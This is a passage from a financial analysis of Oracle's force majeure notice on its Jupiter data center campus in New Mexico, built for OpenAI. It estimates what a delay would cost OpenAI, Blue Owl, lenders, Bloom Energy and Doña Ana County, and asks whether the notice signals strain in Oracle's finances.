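The missed revenue is more than 16 times the largest amount the notice seems likely to postpone, so Oracle has a strong reason to open on time even if Blue Owl grants everything it asked for.

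#### OpenAI

Jupiter's 1.6 GW is about 36% of the 4.5 GW that Oracle agreed to build for OpenAI. A year's delay would force OpenAI to rent computers elsewhere, at whatever price it could get, or to train and run fewer models. OpenAI presumably wouldn't have to pay Oracle for computers it couldn't use, so its main loss would be time.

#### Blue Owl and the banks

Blue Owl would earn $270 million instead of $330 million in the year of the delay. But it would still collect the higher rent for the full planned period afterward, so it would receive more money in total, which may be why it hasn't objected.

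The banks would keep receiving interest, which Oracle pays. Doubts about Oracle are a bigger risk to them, because a half-finished campus without power would be hard to rent to anyone else. Debt linked to the project was trading below 90 cents on the dollar when news of the notice broke. A bank that sold $100 million of its loan at that price would lose more than $10 million.

#### Bloom

Bloom can probably send Jupiter's fuel cells to other customers if crews haven't installed them yet, since its managers say that its contracts allow this. At least 0.85 GW of the contracted capacity is for Jupiter if the campus takes its full 2.45 GW. At the price AEP appears to have paid, that equipment is worth

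850,000 kW × $2,940 per kW ≈ $2.5 billion.

That is about six months of Bloom's total revenue at its third-quarter pace. Bloom could plausibly absorb a delay of that size while demand stays strong. It raised its revenue forecast four weeks after news of the notice broke.

Once the fuel cells are on the site, any delay becomes a problem for their owner, perhaps a Brookfield venture. The owner can't claim the 30% federal tax credit until the equipment enters service. For 0.85 GW, a wait for gas would delay about $750 million in credits. Bloom's maintenance income would presumably start late too.

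董 reports that Sridhar said on the October earnings call that Bloom would never be the bottleneck when a customer opens a data center. That has been true of Jupiter's fuel cells so far, but Oracle can't run them without gas and a permit.

#### Doña Ana County

Only Green Chile Ventures, not the county, is responsible for repaying the bonds, and the two Oracle companies must cover the county's losses from most legal claims over the project. A delay could postpone some of the $24.5 million a year that state economists expected the county to gain in the long run. Construction taxes might make up part of the difference if building also took longer.

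The county has received less tax so far than Oracle's publicity suggests. Oracle (2026) announced in July that the project had delivered almost $80 million in state and county tax revenue. But the same announcement lists $10 million for the county and $29.9 million for the state from January through May. It also says that Oracle has paid 80% of the $50 million it promised for local water systems:

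$10 million + $29.9 million + $40 million = $79.9 million.

Oracle seems to have counted the water payments as taxes. Some of the total could instead be taxes from 2025, but the match is very close.

### Routine protection or a sign of strain

Oracle describes force majeure notices as common in large developments, and most of what is known about this one fits that description. The pipeline was late, the court had just let the permit case resume, and a tenant that waits too long can lose the right to relief. The amount at stake is also small for Oracle. Even $1.06 billion a year is less than 4% of the $28.5 billion it spent on data centers and other capital projects in its latest quarter.

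Oracle's shares fell about 4%, and a measure of its credit risk reached a record. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told Barron's that Oracle was in "the most tenuous of cash positions of all the major hyperscalers". Its quarterly capital spending had more than tripled in a year to $28.5 billion, $5 billion more than its operations brought in. Operations still covered most of the spending, so Oracle wasn't close to running out of money.

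Oracle's finances showed strain well before the notice. *Oracle’s $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo* (2025) reports that Oracle's lease commitments jumped from $100 billion to $248 billion in the three months to November 2025, and that Morgan Stanley forecast its net debt, including leases, would rise from about $105 billion to $290 billion by 2028. The leases run for 15 to 19 years, and analysts cited in CRE Daily's *Data Centers Drive Oracle’s $248B AI Infrastructure Gamble* warned that Oracle's contracts with its customers are much shorter.

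Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025) reports that Blue Owl withdrew from talks to finance an Oracle data center in Michigan in December 2025. But Oracle said its development partner had chosen a better offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025). Both accounts may be partly true. Blue Owl stayed in the New Mexico project.

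Jupiter may already have been behind schedule. After Bloomberg reported that some of Oracle's data centers for OpenAI had been delayed from 2027 to 2028, the researcher Jonathan Koomey told Fortune (2025) that Jupiter was a likely candidate. He was guessing, since Bloomberg hadn't named the sites. If he was right, the notice protects Oracle against a second delay.

The notice is weak evidence that Oracle is short of cash, because it would save so little. The lease is better evidence that financing has become difficult. In the article on the Michigan project, a person familiar with Oracle's deals said the company was getting harsher lease terms than Amazon or Microsoft. At Jupiter, Oracle accepted responsibility for the power and gave up any right to leave, and investors still wanted a discount of more than 10% to buy the project's debt.
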